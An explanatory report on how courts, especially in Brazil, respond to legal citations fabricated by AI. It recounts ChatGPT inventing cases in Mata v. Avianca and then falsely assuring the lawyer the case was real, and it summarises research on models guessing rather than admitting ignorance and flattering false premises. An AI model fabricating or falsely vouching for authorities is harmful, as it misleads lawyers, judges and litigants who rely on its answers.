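# How Courts in Civil Law and Common Law Systems Respond to Legal Authority Fabricated by AI

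## What is a fabricated citation, and why might it matter differently in civil law and common law?

A fabricated citation is a reference to a court decision, a statute or a quotation that does not exist. Since 2023, lawyers, people representing themselves and some judges have copied such references from AI text generators into court documents. In an early and much-cited case, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York relied on "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", supposedly a decision of the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The airline's lawyers could not find it, and the judge, P. Kevin Castel, could not find several of the cited cases. Castel wrote in *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023) that the clerk of the Eleventh Circuit then confirmed that the decision was not authentic and that nobody named Varghese had been a party there since electronic filing began in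 2010.

Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar at the HEC Paris business school, keeps a database of court cases involving AI errors of this kind. It held more than 1,300 cases from around the world by April 2026, according to heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* (2026).

### How a language model produces a case that never existed

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to estimate which words are likely to follow a given passage. It writes by repeating that estimate, one word or part of a word at a time. Unless a developer connects it to a search tool, it does not check law reports or databases as it writes. The result can be a hallucination, which is false content presented as fact.

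Each part of the "Varghese" citation and decision was likely to follow the parts before it, but nothing tied them all to one real case. One of the passenger's lawyers had asked ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, for decisions holding that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the two-year deadline for passenger claims. American cases on this subject tend to be named after a passenger and an airline, and so was this one. The report number, "925 F.3d 1339", refers to page 1339 of volume 925 in the third series of the Federal Reporter, which prints federal appeal decisions. Volume 925 does contain decisions from 2019, the year in the citation, but the number leads to *J.D. v. Azar*, a case from a different court. Two of the three judges named in the text sat on the Eleventh Circuit, and the other sat on the Fifth. The text was written in the style of a judgment and contained more invented precedents and quotations,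 though Castel called its legal analysis "gibberish".

Research on academic references, which have a similar structure, supports the same conclusion. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed a reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked models to supply it without web search. When a model named a real paper, it usually gave the right journal and year, but it often listed the correct first author with invented co-authors. One model paired the exact title of a cardiovascular study with the identifier of an orthodontics paper, much as "Varghese" carried another case's number.

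To find the source of such mixtures, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained a simple classifier for each field of a reference to detect errors from a model's internal activity. A classifier that could spot a wrong author did little better than chance on a wrong title or year. Errors in different fields seem to arise separately, so a correct volume and date are weak evidence that the case name is right. The experiments used scientific references, so applying the finding to law is an inference, although the pattern in *Mata* fits it closely.

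Why does a model not simply leave a gap? Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, answer by comparing the writing of a statement with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. They prove a lower bound on the errors that a model will generate after its initial training:

error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are, which the paper argues is small at this stage. A person's birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small too. That leaves the sorting error, which is large wherever facts follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The page on which a publisher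 printed a judgment is the same sort of fact, since no rule connects it to the parties' names. Thousands of documents repeat the citation of a landmark ruling, while the citation of an obscure order may appear once or never.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) places the root cause of fabrication in next-word training, which favours fluency and plausibility over accuracy. Kalai and colleagues consider that too narrow, because their bound holds for any model fitted to the distribution of language, whether or not it writes word by word. They add that later training does not fix the problem because most tests award a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model tuned to score well will guess. This tendency to guess can change. In the trials by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the requests, but it still invented some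 of the references it supplied. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) found that web search does not remove the problem either.

### Why asking the same model proves little

The New York lawyer asked ChatGPT, "Is Varghese a real case", and it replied that it was and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main American legal databases. The reply came from the same model that had produced the citation, and it drew on no outside record. The lawyer and ChatGPT had also already been discussing the case as real, which made "yes" the natural continuation.

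Training can strengthen this tendency. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research showing that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, and developers use such ratings to adjust models. *Large Legal Fictions* (2024) tested the effect in law by asking models about dissenting opinions that the named judges had never written. Most models tended to accept the false premise and answer accordingly. Llama 2 did best, but often because it denied that the case or the judge existed, although both were real. A chatbot's confirmation or denial therefore does not establish whether a case exists.

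Asking the model several times is slightly more useful. Kalai and colleagues asked one model three times for the first author's birthday and got three different wrong dates. Such disagreement is a warning, but agreement proves much less. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* recounts a test in which ChatGPT, prompted again, returned the same invented titles with different years. Chen and colleagues' classifiers suggest that traces of an error exist inside the model, but a lawyer using a chat window cannot see them. The lawyer has to confirm the citation in the law report, the court's own records or a legal database.

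### Four faults

Citations can be false in different ways, and the differences affect how a court finds them and how confidently it can blame someone. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) classifies errors found in American court filings, and three of the four examples below come from that collection.

The most obvious fault is citing a case that does not exist. A self-represented plaintiff in Nevada cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)", which matches no decision. A search usually exposes this. However, a report number that leads to a different case does not prove that the cited case was fabricated, because a careless lawyer can attach the wrong number to a real judgment.

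A false quotation is harder to spot than an invented case because the cited case is real. In Colorado, a plaintiff quoted a sentence about judges' power to punish bad-faith litigation from *Chambers v. NASCO*, a 1991 Supreme Court decision. *Chambers* does concern that power, but someone has to open the decision and look for the quoted words to find that they are not in it.

Even that is not enough when a lawyer misdescribes a real case. A lawyer in Pennsylvania cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for the rule that a person suing for defamation must identify the exact defamatory words. The decision exists but does not address that point. A reader must work through the judgment to establish this, and in closer cases honest lawyers will disagree about what a decision stands for. Lawyers also stretched precedents long before they had chatbots, so this kind of error is the weakest evidence that anyone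 used AI.

The remaining type is the non-existent statute. Liu and colleagues cover only cases, but a brief might, for example, rely on article 1,100 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure, which ends at article 1,072. Such an error is quick to check because the code is public and numbered. Invented wording attributed to a real article would take a little longer to check.

Fabricated citations include cases and statutes that do not exist, as well as false quotations. A misrepresented citation refers to a real source that does not say what the document cites it for.

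### What a cited decision does in each tradition

In common law systems, such as those of England and the United States, the decisions of higher courts bind the courts below them. Only the reasoning that the higher court needed to reach its result, known as the *ratio decidendi*, is binding. A judge must follow such a decision or show that the present case differs in a way that matters. Decisions from outside the judge's own hierarchy are only persuasive. The filings in *Mata* contained invented cases of both kinds. Eleventh Circuit rulings do not bind a federal judge in New York, so a real "Varghese" would only have been persuasive. But the lawyers also cited "Miller v. United Airlines", supposedly from the Second Circuit, whose rulings do bind that judge. A real "Miller" on the same point could have decided the question.

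Common law judges also rely heavily on the parties' lawyers to set out the law. Writing for the Eleventh Circuit about briefs full of invented cases, Grant (2026) explained in *Akerlund v. Atlas Air, Inc.* that the court expects lawyers to give their best view of the law and reads briefs carefully because they help it reach the right answer. False authority can also spread through the publishing system. Castel attached the text of "Varghese" to his opinion as a warning. *Handling Hallucinations* (UNC Law Library, 2026) recounts that Westlaw and Lexis both at first included the full text and added links from its citations to other fake cases, then removed it within days.

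A judge in a civil law system, such as that of France, Italy or Brazil, starts from a code. The French Civil Code even forbids judges to lay down general rules when they decide a case. Earlier decisions show how courts have read an article of the code, and a long, consistent line of them carries considerable weight, but in principle they are persuasive rather than binding unless a statute says otherwise. Under the maxim *iura novit curia* ("the court knows the law"), the parties present their facts and claims, and the judge has an independent duty to find and apply the right rule, whether or not anyone has pleaded it, normally within the limits of what the parties asked for. In theory, then, a judge who strikes out a fabricated citation is no worse off than if the lawyer had cited nothing.

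The difference between the two systems is less clear in practice. Civil law codes use broad terms such as "good faith", and lawyers look at court decisions to learn what those terms require. Common law judges also do their own research, as Castel did.

### Brazil as a hybrid

Brazil belongs to the civil law family by origin. Portugal brought Roman-derived law there in the colonial period, and the system rests on codes and legislation, as the Library of Congress (2015) explains. Its current Code of Civil Procedure, Câmara dos Deputados' *Lei 13105* (2015), nevertheless gives precedent a formal role. Article 926 requires courts to make their case law uniform and keep it "stable, intact and coherent". It also tells them to issue *súmulas*, short numbered statements of the position that their decisions have settled on. Article 927 then lists what judges and courts "observarão", which translates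 roughly as "shall observe":

- decisions of the Supreme Federal Court (STF) when it reviews the constitutionality of a law in the abstract;
- binding súmulas (*súmulas vinculantes*);
- rulings in special procedures for repetitive claims and appeals, and in cases that a court takes up because of their wider importance;
- ordinary súmulas of the STF on constitutional matters and of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) on federal statutes;
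- the position of the full court, or its special body, to which the judge belongs.

A constitutional amendment introduced the binding súmula in 2004, before the code, according to *The Brazilian model of precedents*, a thesis comparing Brazilian practice with the English model. Only the STF can issue one. It binds public administration as well as the courts, and a party can challenge a decision that departs from it through a special action, the *reclamação*, as the law firm Machado Meyer explains in *Binding precedents pursuant to the Brazilian Procedure Code*. Its form is closer to a small statute than to an English precedent, because the rule is written as a numbered sentence and the reader does not have to extract it from a judgment.

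The binding force of the rest of the list is disputed. The entry on *súmula vinculante* in the legal dictionary TransLegal says that higher courts' decisions usually do not bind lower courts in Brazil, and treats the binding súmula as the exception. Machado Meyer also counts the rulings on repetitive claims and appeals as binding. Brazilian scholars have argued over what "observarão" requires and whether an ordinary statute could impose such a duty.

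Two other provisions give a citation practical force whatever the answer. Under article 932, the reporting judge alone rejects an appeal that conflicts with a súmula of the STF, the STJ or the judge's own court. Under article 489, a judgment counts as unreasoned if the judge does not follow a precedent that a party has invoked and fails to show that the case differs or that the precedent no longer holds. A Brazilian judge therefore cannot ignore a cited precedent and has reason to check whether it exists.

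### Two expectations

This contrast suggests that common law courts should punish fabrication more severely, because an invented precedent there imitates something that can dictate the result. Brazil allows this to be tested within one country. If the punishment depends on the weight of precedent, Brazilian courts should react more sharply to an invented binding súmula than to an invented ruling of an ordinary appeal court. But the harms that Castel listed in *Mata* give a reason to doubt this expectation: the opponent's wasted money, the court's wasted time, damage to the reputation of judges named as authors, and cynicism about the legal profession. None of these depends on precedent being binding, so all of them can occur in a court that decides from a code.

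The other expectation is that civil law courts can disregard a false citation and decide from the code, so the fabrication wastes time but rarely changes the outcome. This is most plausible when a party supplies the citation and the judge looks it up. It is much less plausible when the judge relied on the citation, because under *iura novit curia* knowing the law is the judge's own job.

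## What did Brazil do when a judge's ruling cited precedents that did not exist?

In 2023 a federal judge in Acre, a state in the Brazilian Amazon, signed a ruling that relied on decisions ChatGPT had invented and attributed to the Superior Court of Justice (STJ). The false citations came from the judge's own office, not from a lawyer. The National Justice Council (CNJ), which disciplines Brazil's judges and makes administrative rules for the courts, said it believed this was the country's first such case.

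### The Acre ruling

According to Neri (2023), in *Judge allegedly invented thesis using ChatGPT*, a note for a Brazilian law firm, the losing side's lawyer realised that the STJ case law behind the decision was fictitious and reported it to the regional inspectorate. This office supervises federal judges in the First Region, which includes Acre. The losing side has much more reason than the winner to look up the authorities in a judgment.

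The judge, Jefferson Rodrigues, told the authorities that a "trusted advisor" had written the ruling with help from AI. He called the error a "mere mistake" and blamed judges' workload, according to Gulf News' *Brazilian judge faces probe for AI-generated errors in ruling with ChatGPT*. In Neri's account, the advisor, a civil servant, wrote only part of the text. Either way, both the judge and the advisor could have checked the precedents before publication, and neither caught the problem.

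Gulf News says the ruling wrongly attributed past decisions to the STJ, which could also mean that it credited real decisions to the wrong court. On 31 October 2023 the inspectorate's head, Néviton Guedes, signed the Tribunal Regional Federal da 1ª Região's *Circular Coger 33/2023* (2023), a warning to every federal judge and court employee in the region. The circular does not name Rodrigues, but it reports that a generative AI tool, which someone had used to help draft a judicial act, had returned "precedentes inexistentes", or non-existent precedents, so the citations were fabricated.

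The circular says that language models are useful for revising text but were not designed to be reliable sources for research. It recommends that judges and staff not search for precedents with open AI tools that the judiciary's oversight bodies have not approved. Because this is only advice, a judge who ran such a search would not automatically have broken a rule.

The circular places the duty to supervise on the judge and instructs staff, interns and other collaborators to contribute to it. So an aide's mistake explains how the false precedents got into the draft, but does not relieve the judge of the duty to check. Guedes derived this duty from a 2020 CNJ resolution, which already required a competent authority to examine whatever an AI system proposed. Gulf News's statement that Brazil had no laws regulating judges' use of AI was true of statutes, but the courts did have an administrative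 rule.

The CNJ confirmed on 13 November that it was investigating, as The Star's *Brazil judge investigated for AI errors in ruling* reported. It gave Rodrigues 15 days to explain further. Neri wrote a month later that the initial investigation "was filed" with the inspectorate and that the CNJ would now analyse the case. "Filed" is probably a literal translation of *arquivada*, which means shelved. If so, the inspectorate closed its own investigation and the CNJ then took up the case.

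None of these accounts records how the CNJ inquiry ended, whether Rodrigues was penalized, or whether a higher court corrected the ruling. The best-documented result of the case is the circular.

### The request to ban ChatGPT

When the CNJ summoned Rodrigues, it had already spent about nine months considering a request to keep ChatGPT out of judicial decisions. The applicant wanted an immediate order forbidding judges to use it to issue or justify decisions, followed by rules that would allow it only for recreational purposes. Article 5 of the Constitution guarantees that only the competent authority will try a case, and the applicant argued that judges therefore cannot transfer that power to an AI program. The applicant also complained that ChatGPT's answer in a hypothetical case had omitted Brazil's specific law on genocide.

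According to the CNJ's *Procedimento de Controle Administrativo 0000416-89.2023.2.00.0000* (2024), the councillor in charge, João Paulo Schoucair, refused the immediate order on 17 February 2023 because the applicant had supplied no evidence that Brazilian courts were using ChatGPT. The CNJ's technology department then suggested four measures to reduce the risks and a working group to consider new rules. The council's technology committee agreed.

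The committee thought the applicant had chosen the wrong procedure, because that procedure is for reviewing a particular administrative act and the petition identified none. But it took the underlying concern seriously. The 2020 resolution dealt with software that courts developed themselves or with partners, and the committee acknowledged that its drafters had not had tools like ChatGPT in mind.

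The full council unanimously rejected the request on 21 June 2024 and left the matter to the working group, which the CNJ had set up in the meantime. The council reasoned that these tools could make courts more efficient, as long as judges could still review and control the results.

Schoucair wrote in the opinion the council adopted that the applicant had not shown any use of ChatGPT in the Brazilian judiciary, even though the CNJ had summoned a judge over such use in the Acre case seven months earlier. The statement concerned what this applicant had proved, and it did not decide the outcome, because the council treated the petition as a general request and ruled on its merits anyway. Still, the decision does not mention Acre or the risk of invented precedents, although it quotes OpenAI's warning that ChatGPT can give plausible but incorrect answers.

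A ban would have given the CNJ a simpler rule to apply to Rodrigues. It might not have prevented the ruling, since an aide used ChatGPT in the drafting and it took an outside lawyer to find the nonexistent precedents.

### What Resolution 615 requires of judges

The CNJ issued new rules the following year in *Resolução Nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025). Its preamble cites the working group's report and the committee's opinion in the ban case, so the failed petition contributed to the rules. The CNJ published the resolution in its official gazette on 14 March 2025. It took effect 120 days later, in mid-July, and replaced the 2020 resolution.

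Several articles deal with human review. Article 10 prohibits tools that don't allow a person to review their results, or that make the user wholly dependent on them. Article 34 says that the courts' computer systems must *require* human supervision and let the judge change anything the AI produces. The passage Guedes quoted from the 2020 resolution said only that systems must *permit* supervision. Nothing had prevented the judge in Acre from checking the draft, so the stronger wording addresses a real weakness. It is less clear how software can require supervision, since a box that the judge ticks before signing might satisfy the article even if nobody had looked up a precedent.

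Article 32 goes further and requires that users be able to examine the generated content in detail, along with the data, premises and method behind it. This is difficult to apply to a chatbot, because there may be no document behind a citation for the judge to examine. Article 20 is more practical, since it requires the systems that courts buy to provide up-to-date references "whenever available".

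Articles 19 and 20 state the judge's responsibility in the same terms. AI may support a decision, but nobody may use it to decide a case without the judge's guidance, interpretation, verification and review. The judge remains "integralmente responsável pelas decisões tomadas e pelas informações nelas contidas" (fully responsible for the decisions made and for the information in them). Because this responsibility extends to the information in a decision, the judge is answerable for a false precedent even if the result would have been the same without it.

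However, the resolution does not define verification or require judges to find each cited decision in the issuing court's own database. Article 19 provides for training and a plain-language manual on the tools' risks and how to correct their errors, which could include this step. Without that guidance, a judge might read a draft closely, find the reasoning sound and consider it verified, even though a well-written fabrication can pass that kind of review.

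Time is another difficulty. Rodrigues blamed his workload for the error, and workload is also a reason judges adopt AI. Galf (2026), in *Judiciário vive transição da IA sob entusiasmo, desconfiança e desafios para controle*, interviewed Roberto Luiz Corcioli Filho, a São Paulo judge who moved to a civil court expecting to use AI to handle the "absurd" volume of repetitive work. Corcioli discussed this openly with his staff when he arrived and said he insists on checking everything. This is one judge's account of his own practice, but it illustrates a trade-off, since looking up every precedent uses some of the time that AI saves.

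### Which tools judges may use

Under Resolution 615, judges and staff should preferably use AI tools that the court supplies and monitors. If a court offers no AI system trained and customised for judicial work, article 19 allows them to take out private subscriptions. They must complete training first, and they may not enter confidential case material into an outside system unless it is anonymised or protected by technical safeguards. Judges who subscribe must report their use to the court, and managers must report use by their team members, which would include a judge's aide working with ChatGPT.

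This reverses the default in the 2023 circular, in which Guedes advised against using open tools for precedent research unless an oversight body had approved them. Under the resolution, judges may use publicly available models on the stated conditions, but the national AI committee it creates may later restrict or prohibit a particular product.

The resolution also sorts uses by risk in an annex, and judges may not use private or outside models for high-risk tasks. Concluding how a rule or precedent applies to particular facts is high-risk. Detecting relevant precedents and producing text to help a judge draft a decision are low-risk, as long as a human keeps control. In the Acre case, the circular describes a drafting assistant that returned precedents, which closely matches these low-risk tasks.

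The boundary is also hard to draw in practice. A draft that cites an STJ decision and explains why it defeats the claim helps with the writing, but it also applies a precedent to the facts. If the judge only skims it, a tool classified as low-risk has in effect done the high-risk task. The classification matters because high-risk systems need regular audits and an assessment of their effect on fundamental rights, while low-risk systems need only monitoring and periodic review.

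### Audits and penalties

The national committee sets the audit procedure and can give a court a deadline for correcting a fault. Under article 42, courts must report "adverse events" to the committee within 72 hours of identifying them, with the causes and the corrective steps. Adverse events are incidents that harm a system's operation, data security or the provision of services. A ruling based on invented precedents could count as harm to the provision of services, but the article does not mention false output, and a court could read it as covering only outages and data leaks.

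The committee's monitoring is expressly non-disciplinary, but the committee can refer its findings to the body with power to act. The resolution sets no penalty for a judge who signs a ruling containing a fabricated citation. Such a case would go through the ordinary disciplinary system, as the Acre case did. Brazilian courts have, however, fined lawyers for submitting fabricated citations.

The CNJ's *Resolução Nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) amended the earlier resolution, but it changed only the membership of the national committee and left the rules on verification and responsibility as they were.

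### What the parties are told

Article 33 requires courts to tell outside users, including lawyers and the public, when the services they receive involve AI. It exempts the text of judicial decisions, and article 19 also lets the judge decide whether to disclose the use of AI there. The court's internal system must record the use of AI automatically, but this record is for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

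A November 2026 manual from the Rio de Janeiro judges' school describes the same arrangement. According to *Judiciário ganha manual de boas práticas para uso de IA* (Queiroz, 2026), the manual says that AI can take part in almost every stage of preparing a decision without the judge expressly telling the parties.

There is a reasonable case for optional disclosure. The judge is responsible for the whole text whichever tool helped to write it, and a notice might by itself encourage losing parties to appeal. The resolution also says that transparency should not damage the credibility of judicial decisions. The Acre case supports mandatory disclosure, because an outside lawyer caught the error and a notice would give other lawyers a reason to check the precedents in a ruling that otherwise looks normal.

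Few judges give such notice regularly. CNJ data show that only 5.5% systematically disclose their use of AI, while use has risen sharply, according to Motta (2026) in *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna*, a December article in the magazine Veja. The remaining 94.5% include judges who disclose occasionally and, if the figure is a share of all judges, those who never use AI and have nothing to disclose. Because disclosure in decisions is optional, judges in this group have not necessarily broken any rule.

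Article 12 gives the bar association, prosecutors and public defenders access to audit and monitoring reports on the courts' AI systems. These reports could show lawyers that a tool often invents precedents, but not whether a judge used it to help write a particular ruling.

### Can a fabricated precedent undo a judgment?

Resolution 615 regulates how judges use AI, but general law determines what happens to a defective ruling. The main rule is article 93 of the Constitution, which requires courts to give reasons for all their decisions and makes an unreasoned decision void. This duty lets the losing party see why it lost and gives an appeal court something to review. Invented authority undermines both purposes because nobody can examine the source cited for the ruling.

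Article 489 of the Code of Civil Procedure makes the duty more specific. It keeps judges from ignoring a cited precedent, and it also treats a judgment as unreasoned if the judge invokes a precedent without identifying the reasoning that decided it and showing that the present case fits. A judge cannot meet that test with an invented precedent, because there is no earlier reasoning to identify, however persuasive the AI's summary is.

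A false citation need not void the whole judgment. Suppose a judge orders a bank to repay a customer because the contract and an article of the Civil Code require it, then adds a non-existent STJ decision in support. The contract and the article still justify the order. But if the judge relied on the invented decision to settle a disputed reading of the article, removing it leaves a gap in the reasoning. Article 282 of the Code of Civil Procedure lends some support to this distinction, since it bars courts from repeating a defective step that harmed no party.

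Annulment may not change the result either, since the losing party may lose again on real authority. Under article 1,013, an appeal court that annuls a judgment for lack of reasons must decide the merits itself if the case is ready. This fits the expectation that a civil law court can discard a false citation and decide from the code, but the appeal court can do so only if someone finds the error while an appeal is still possible. Once a judgment is final, the party normally needs a separate action to set it aside, which has narrower grounds and usually a two-year limit.

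In *Acórdão Nº 2040194*, an appeal panel of the Federal District's court of justice (TJDFT) annulled a judgment over the use of AI. The case began in 2025 as a small claim involving a customer and Banco do Brasil, and both sides appealed after the first judge partly upheld the claim. The panel raised the question of annulment on its own initiative and did not reach the merits. In the decision's headings, it describes the problem as the use of AI to write judgments, with an "indication of possible error".

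The TJDFT annulled such a ruling, citing the constitutional duty to give reasons and the parties' right to be heard. It accepted that judges may use technology for support, but held the judge "fully and exclusively" responsible for the decision and sent the case back for a new analysis. That wording is stricter than the 2023 circular, which expected staff to share the duty of care.

The headings of the Banco do Brasil decision do not mention a fabricated precedent, so the decision supports annulment on that ground only by analogy. The analogy is fairly strong. If possible error in an AI-written judgment can justify sending a case back, a citation contradicted by the STJ's records gives an appeal court firmer evidence, at least where the judge relied on that citation.

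A leftover AI prompt is weaker evidence. Courts in Minas Gerais in February 2026 and Santa Catarina in September 2026 published rulings that still contained instructions to an AI system. Such a prompt shows that someone used AI, which is lawful for drafting under Resolution 615, and that nobody proofread the final text properly, but it does not show that any precedent in the ruling is false. It could support an appeal if it showed that the judge had left the decision itself to the model. Otherwise, it mainly gives the parties a good reason to look up the citations.

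## How do Brazilian courts punish lawyers who cite fabricated precedents?

Brazilian courts usually treat a fabricated citation as bad-faith litigation (*litigância de má-fé*), the civil law wrong of abusing court proceedings. The Code of Civil Procedure punishes this with a fine of less than 10% of the value of the claim. But the fine targets the party, and the code leaves it to the Brazilian bar association (OAB) to discipline the lawyer who wrote the document. Clients can therefore be fined for precedents they never saw. Some labour courts now fine the lawyer instead, although a 2026 decision of the Supreme Federal Court (STF) casts doubt on their power to do so.

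### What the code provides

Article 77 of the code, as published by the Câmara dos Deputados, requires the parties, their lawyers and everyone else who takes part in a case to state the facts truthfully and not to put forward a claim or defence they know to be baseless. Neither duty quite fits an invented precedent, because a precedent is a matter of law rather than fact, and a lawyer who trusted a chatbot may have believed the argument was sound.

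The same article sets a contempt fine of up to 20% of the value of the claim for people who disobey or obstruct court orders or unlawfully alter the thing in dispute. Citing a false precedent would not normally trigger this fine. Paragraph 6 also exempts lawyers from it, whether they work for the state or privately. The judge must instead write to their professional body, which decides whether to discipline them.

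Courts therefore turn to articles 79 to 81. Article 79 makes anyone who litigates in bad faith "as plaintiff, defendant or intervener" liable for the loss this causes. Article 80 lists seven kinds of bad faith, including altering the truth of the facts, using the case for an illegal purpose and appealing merely to cause delay. The fifth kind, acting recklessly (*temerário*) at any stage of the case, is the closest match for an unchecked citation.

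Under article 81, the judge must then impose a fine of more than 1% and less than 10% of the adjusted value of the claim, even if the other side has not asked for one. If the claim's value is trivial or cannot be estimated, the fine can reach ten times the minimum wage. The party in bad faith must also compensate the opponent and pay the opponent's legal fees and expenses. Labour courts apply article 793-C of the labour code, which sets the same percentages.

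### A false binding súmula before the Supreme Federal Court

A dismissed public servant from Bahia asked the STF to overturn a ruling of the Superior Labour Court that had left his dismissal in place. A criminal court had acquitted him, and he argued that this ruled out any administrative punishment. Because he brought a *reclamação*, he had to show that the ruling departed from a binding STF precedent.

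In the STF's *Reclamação 78.890 Bahia*, decided by Justice Cristiano Zanin on 12 May 2025, the court could not locate three of the decisions the petition cited. The petition misrepresented a fourth, which was real but concerned inflation adjustments to workers' severance accounts. It also falsely quoted Binding Súmula 6 as saying that a criminal acquittal prevents an administrative penalty for the same act. The real súmula allows the state to pay soldiers in their initial military service less than the minimum wage. Zanin ruled without asking the labour court for its side, so no opponent had to point out the errors.

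Every page of the petition carried the watermark "Criado com MobiOffice" (created with MobiOffice). Zanin found that the product's website advertised a free AI writing assistant. The watermark alone proves only which office software the lawyer used, but together with the non-existent decisions, it led Zanin to conclude that the lawyer had "possibly" used AI and had filed the result without any review. The finding of bad faith rested on the reckless conduct covered by article 80, because the lawyer had falsely claimed that binding precedents supported the petition, and did not depend on Zanin's conclusion about AI.

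Zanin rejected the complaint, which would have failed anyway because the one real decision among the four bound only the parties to it and because a *reclamação* is not a substitute for an appeal. He ordered the client to pay double the initial court costs, although he attributed the failure to the lawyer. He also sent the decision to the OAB's national council and its Bahia branch because the lawyer might have broken the Statute of Advocacy, which governs the profession. The court again found bad faith when it ruled on an internal appeal in June 2025, according to *Inteligência Artificial e Advocacia* (2025), an essay published by IAB Nacional, a lawyers' institute.

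### Referral to the bar without a fine

In May 2026 Justice Rogerio Schietti Cruz of the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) considered a habeas corpus petition for a man detained before trial on suspicion of drug trafficking in Minas Gerais. The petition cited 16 decisions, and Schietti found errors in every citation, according to Correio da Manhã's *STJ identifica citações falsas de IA em habeas corpus* (2026). Some named the wrong reporting judge or panel, and others included passages that did not appear in the decision cited.

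Schietti asked the lawyer whether AI had helped write the petition. The lawyer admitted to "occasional" use but said he had reviewed the text before filing it. Schietti did not believe this. The petition consisted almost entirely of precedents, with no legal argument of its own and nothing connecting them to the facts. A lawyer who had opened the 16 decisions would also have noticed that they did not match.

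Schietti wrote that using AI in legal work is not wrong in itself but does not excuse lawyers from checking what they sign. He still examined the merits because the man was in custody, found that the lower court had given adequate reasons for detaining him, and refused the request for immediate release. He referred the lawyer to the OAB, and Correio da Manhã mentions no fine. Under the ordinary rule, a fine would have fallen on the detained man, who had already been harmed because his lawyer gave the court no usable argument for his release.

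The Tocantins court of justice also chose referral the following month. A bank customer with heavy debts wanted to limit the loan payments taken from his salary, and his lawyer appealed after a judge refused a provisional order. The appeal cited "Súmula 1085/STJ", which supposedly treated deductions above 35% of net pay as abusive. No such súmula exists. The STJ does have a binding thesis numbered 1085, but it allows deductions from a current account if the customer authorised them in advance. The reporting judge, Adolfo Amaro Mendes, noticed the contradiction and asked the OAB to investigate.

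This lawyer denied using AI in a statement printed in RedeTV!'s *Julgador aponta uso de inteligência artificial e pede punição a advogado* (2026). He said he had meant to cite the STJ's "tema 185" and had mixed up the references. A mix-up would explain the label, but it would explain the wording only if tema 185 says what the appeal claimed. He added that judges also issue rulings with mistakes, some of which have nothing to do with the case, and that lawyers do not presume bad faith in response. He planned to appeal and to file a complaint against Mendes.

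### Client or lawyer

Three decisions from the state of Mato Grosso, all reported between July and September 2026, show how far courts disagree about who should pay.

The first came in July from the regional labour court. A worker had asked the court to recognise that her employer's conduct entitled her to leave with severance pay, and her petition cited five labour rulings that did not exist. The trial judge fined the worker 2% of the value of the claim and refused to write to the OAB, saying the company could do so itself. The company appealed and asked for a 10% fine and a referral. MidiaNews' *TRT-MT multa advogado por usar precedentes falsos gerados por IA* (2026) reports that the appeal panel instead moved the fine from the worker to her lawyer and made the referral.

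The panel's reporting judge, Paulo Barrionuevo, reasoned that the fine is meant to punish and deter as well as compensate, so the person who did wrong must pay it. Only lawyers may draft legal arguments and check precedents for a client. The worker was a layperson who could not have known that the rulings were false, and fining her would attribute to her an intention she had no way to form. Barrionuevo also relied on the principle that a punishment must not pass from the offender to someone else.

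In August, Juliano Girardello, a labour judge in Cuiabá, applied the same reasoning, that legal research is the lawyer's responsibility, when he fined a lawyer but not her client (Freitas, 2026, *Advogada é condenada por usar jurisprudência falsa gerada por IA*). The lawyer was defending against a claim by a former teacher at Fundação Bradesco. She had cited rulings of the regional labour court with invented case numbers, judges and dates, and had attributed to the jurist Maurício Godinho Delgado something that his book did not contain. The fine was 9.9% of the value of the claim, payable to the teacher. The judge's reasoning is less persuasive here than in the worker's case if the client was the foundation itself, since a large institution can employ people to check its lawyers' work.

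In September the state's ordinary court of justice instead fined only the plaintiff. He wanted to set aside a final decision over the sale of two rural properties, in a case worth R$1,047,432.98. His filings cited numerous STJ rulings, and he later asked the court to disregard ten of them. The reporting judge, Marcos Regenold, found that he had also relied on Súmula 586 of the STJ for a rule about seizing a debtor's assets, when the real súmula concerns the choice of a trustee in certain property loans. MidiaNews' *TJ-MT multa autor de ação após uso de precedente inventado por IA* (2026) reports that the plaintiff was still fined 3%, although Regenold said that the duty of truthfulness rests on both the party and the professional who signs.

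The First Panel of Sergipe's labour court also fined the client, a company whose lawyer had used AI and invented precedents, according to Souto's *TRT multa empresa após advogada usar IA e inventar precedentes judiciais* (2026). In July another court found a public body, the council that regulates engineers in Rio Grande do Sul (CREA-RS), guilty of bad-faith litigation after it used generative AI, according to *CREA-RS é condenado por litigância de má-fé após usar IA generativa* (Justiça em Foco, 2026).

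A practical argument for fining the client is that a company that risks a fine has a reason to ask how its lawyers do their research and to change firms if the answer is poor. But an individual worker who hires a lawyer once has neither the knowledge nor the bargaining power to do this.

### May a court fine the lawyer at all?

In March 2026 Justice Dias Toffoli of the STF annulled personal fines on a lawyer in the state of Amazonas. The case did not involve AI. A small claims court had accused the lawyer of abusive mass litigation and fined him 10% of the claim's value in each of about thirty lawsuits.

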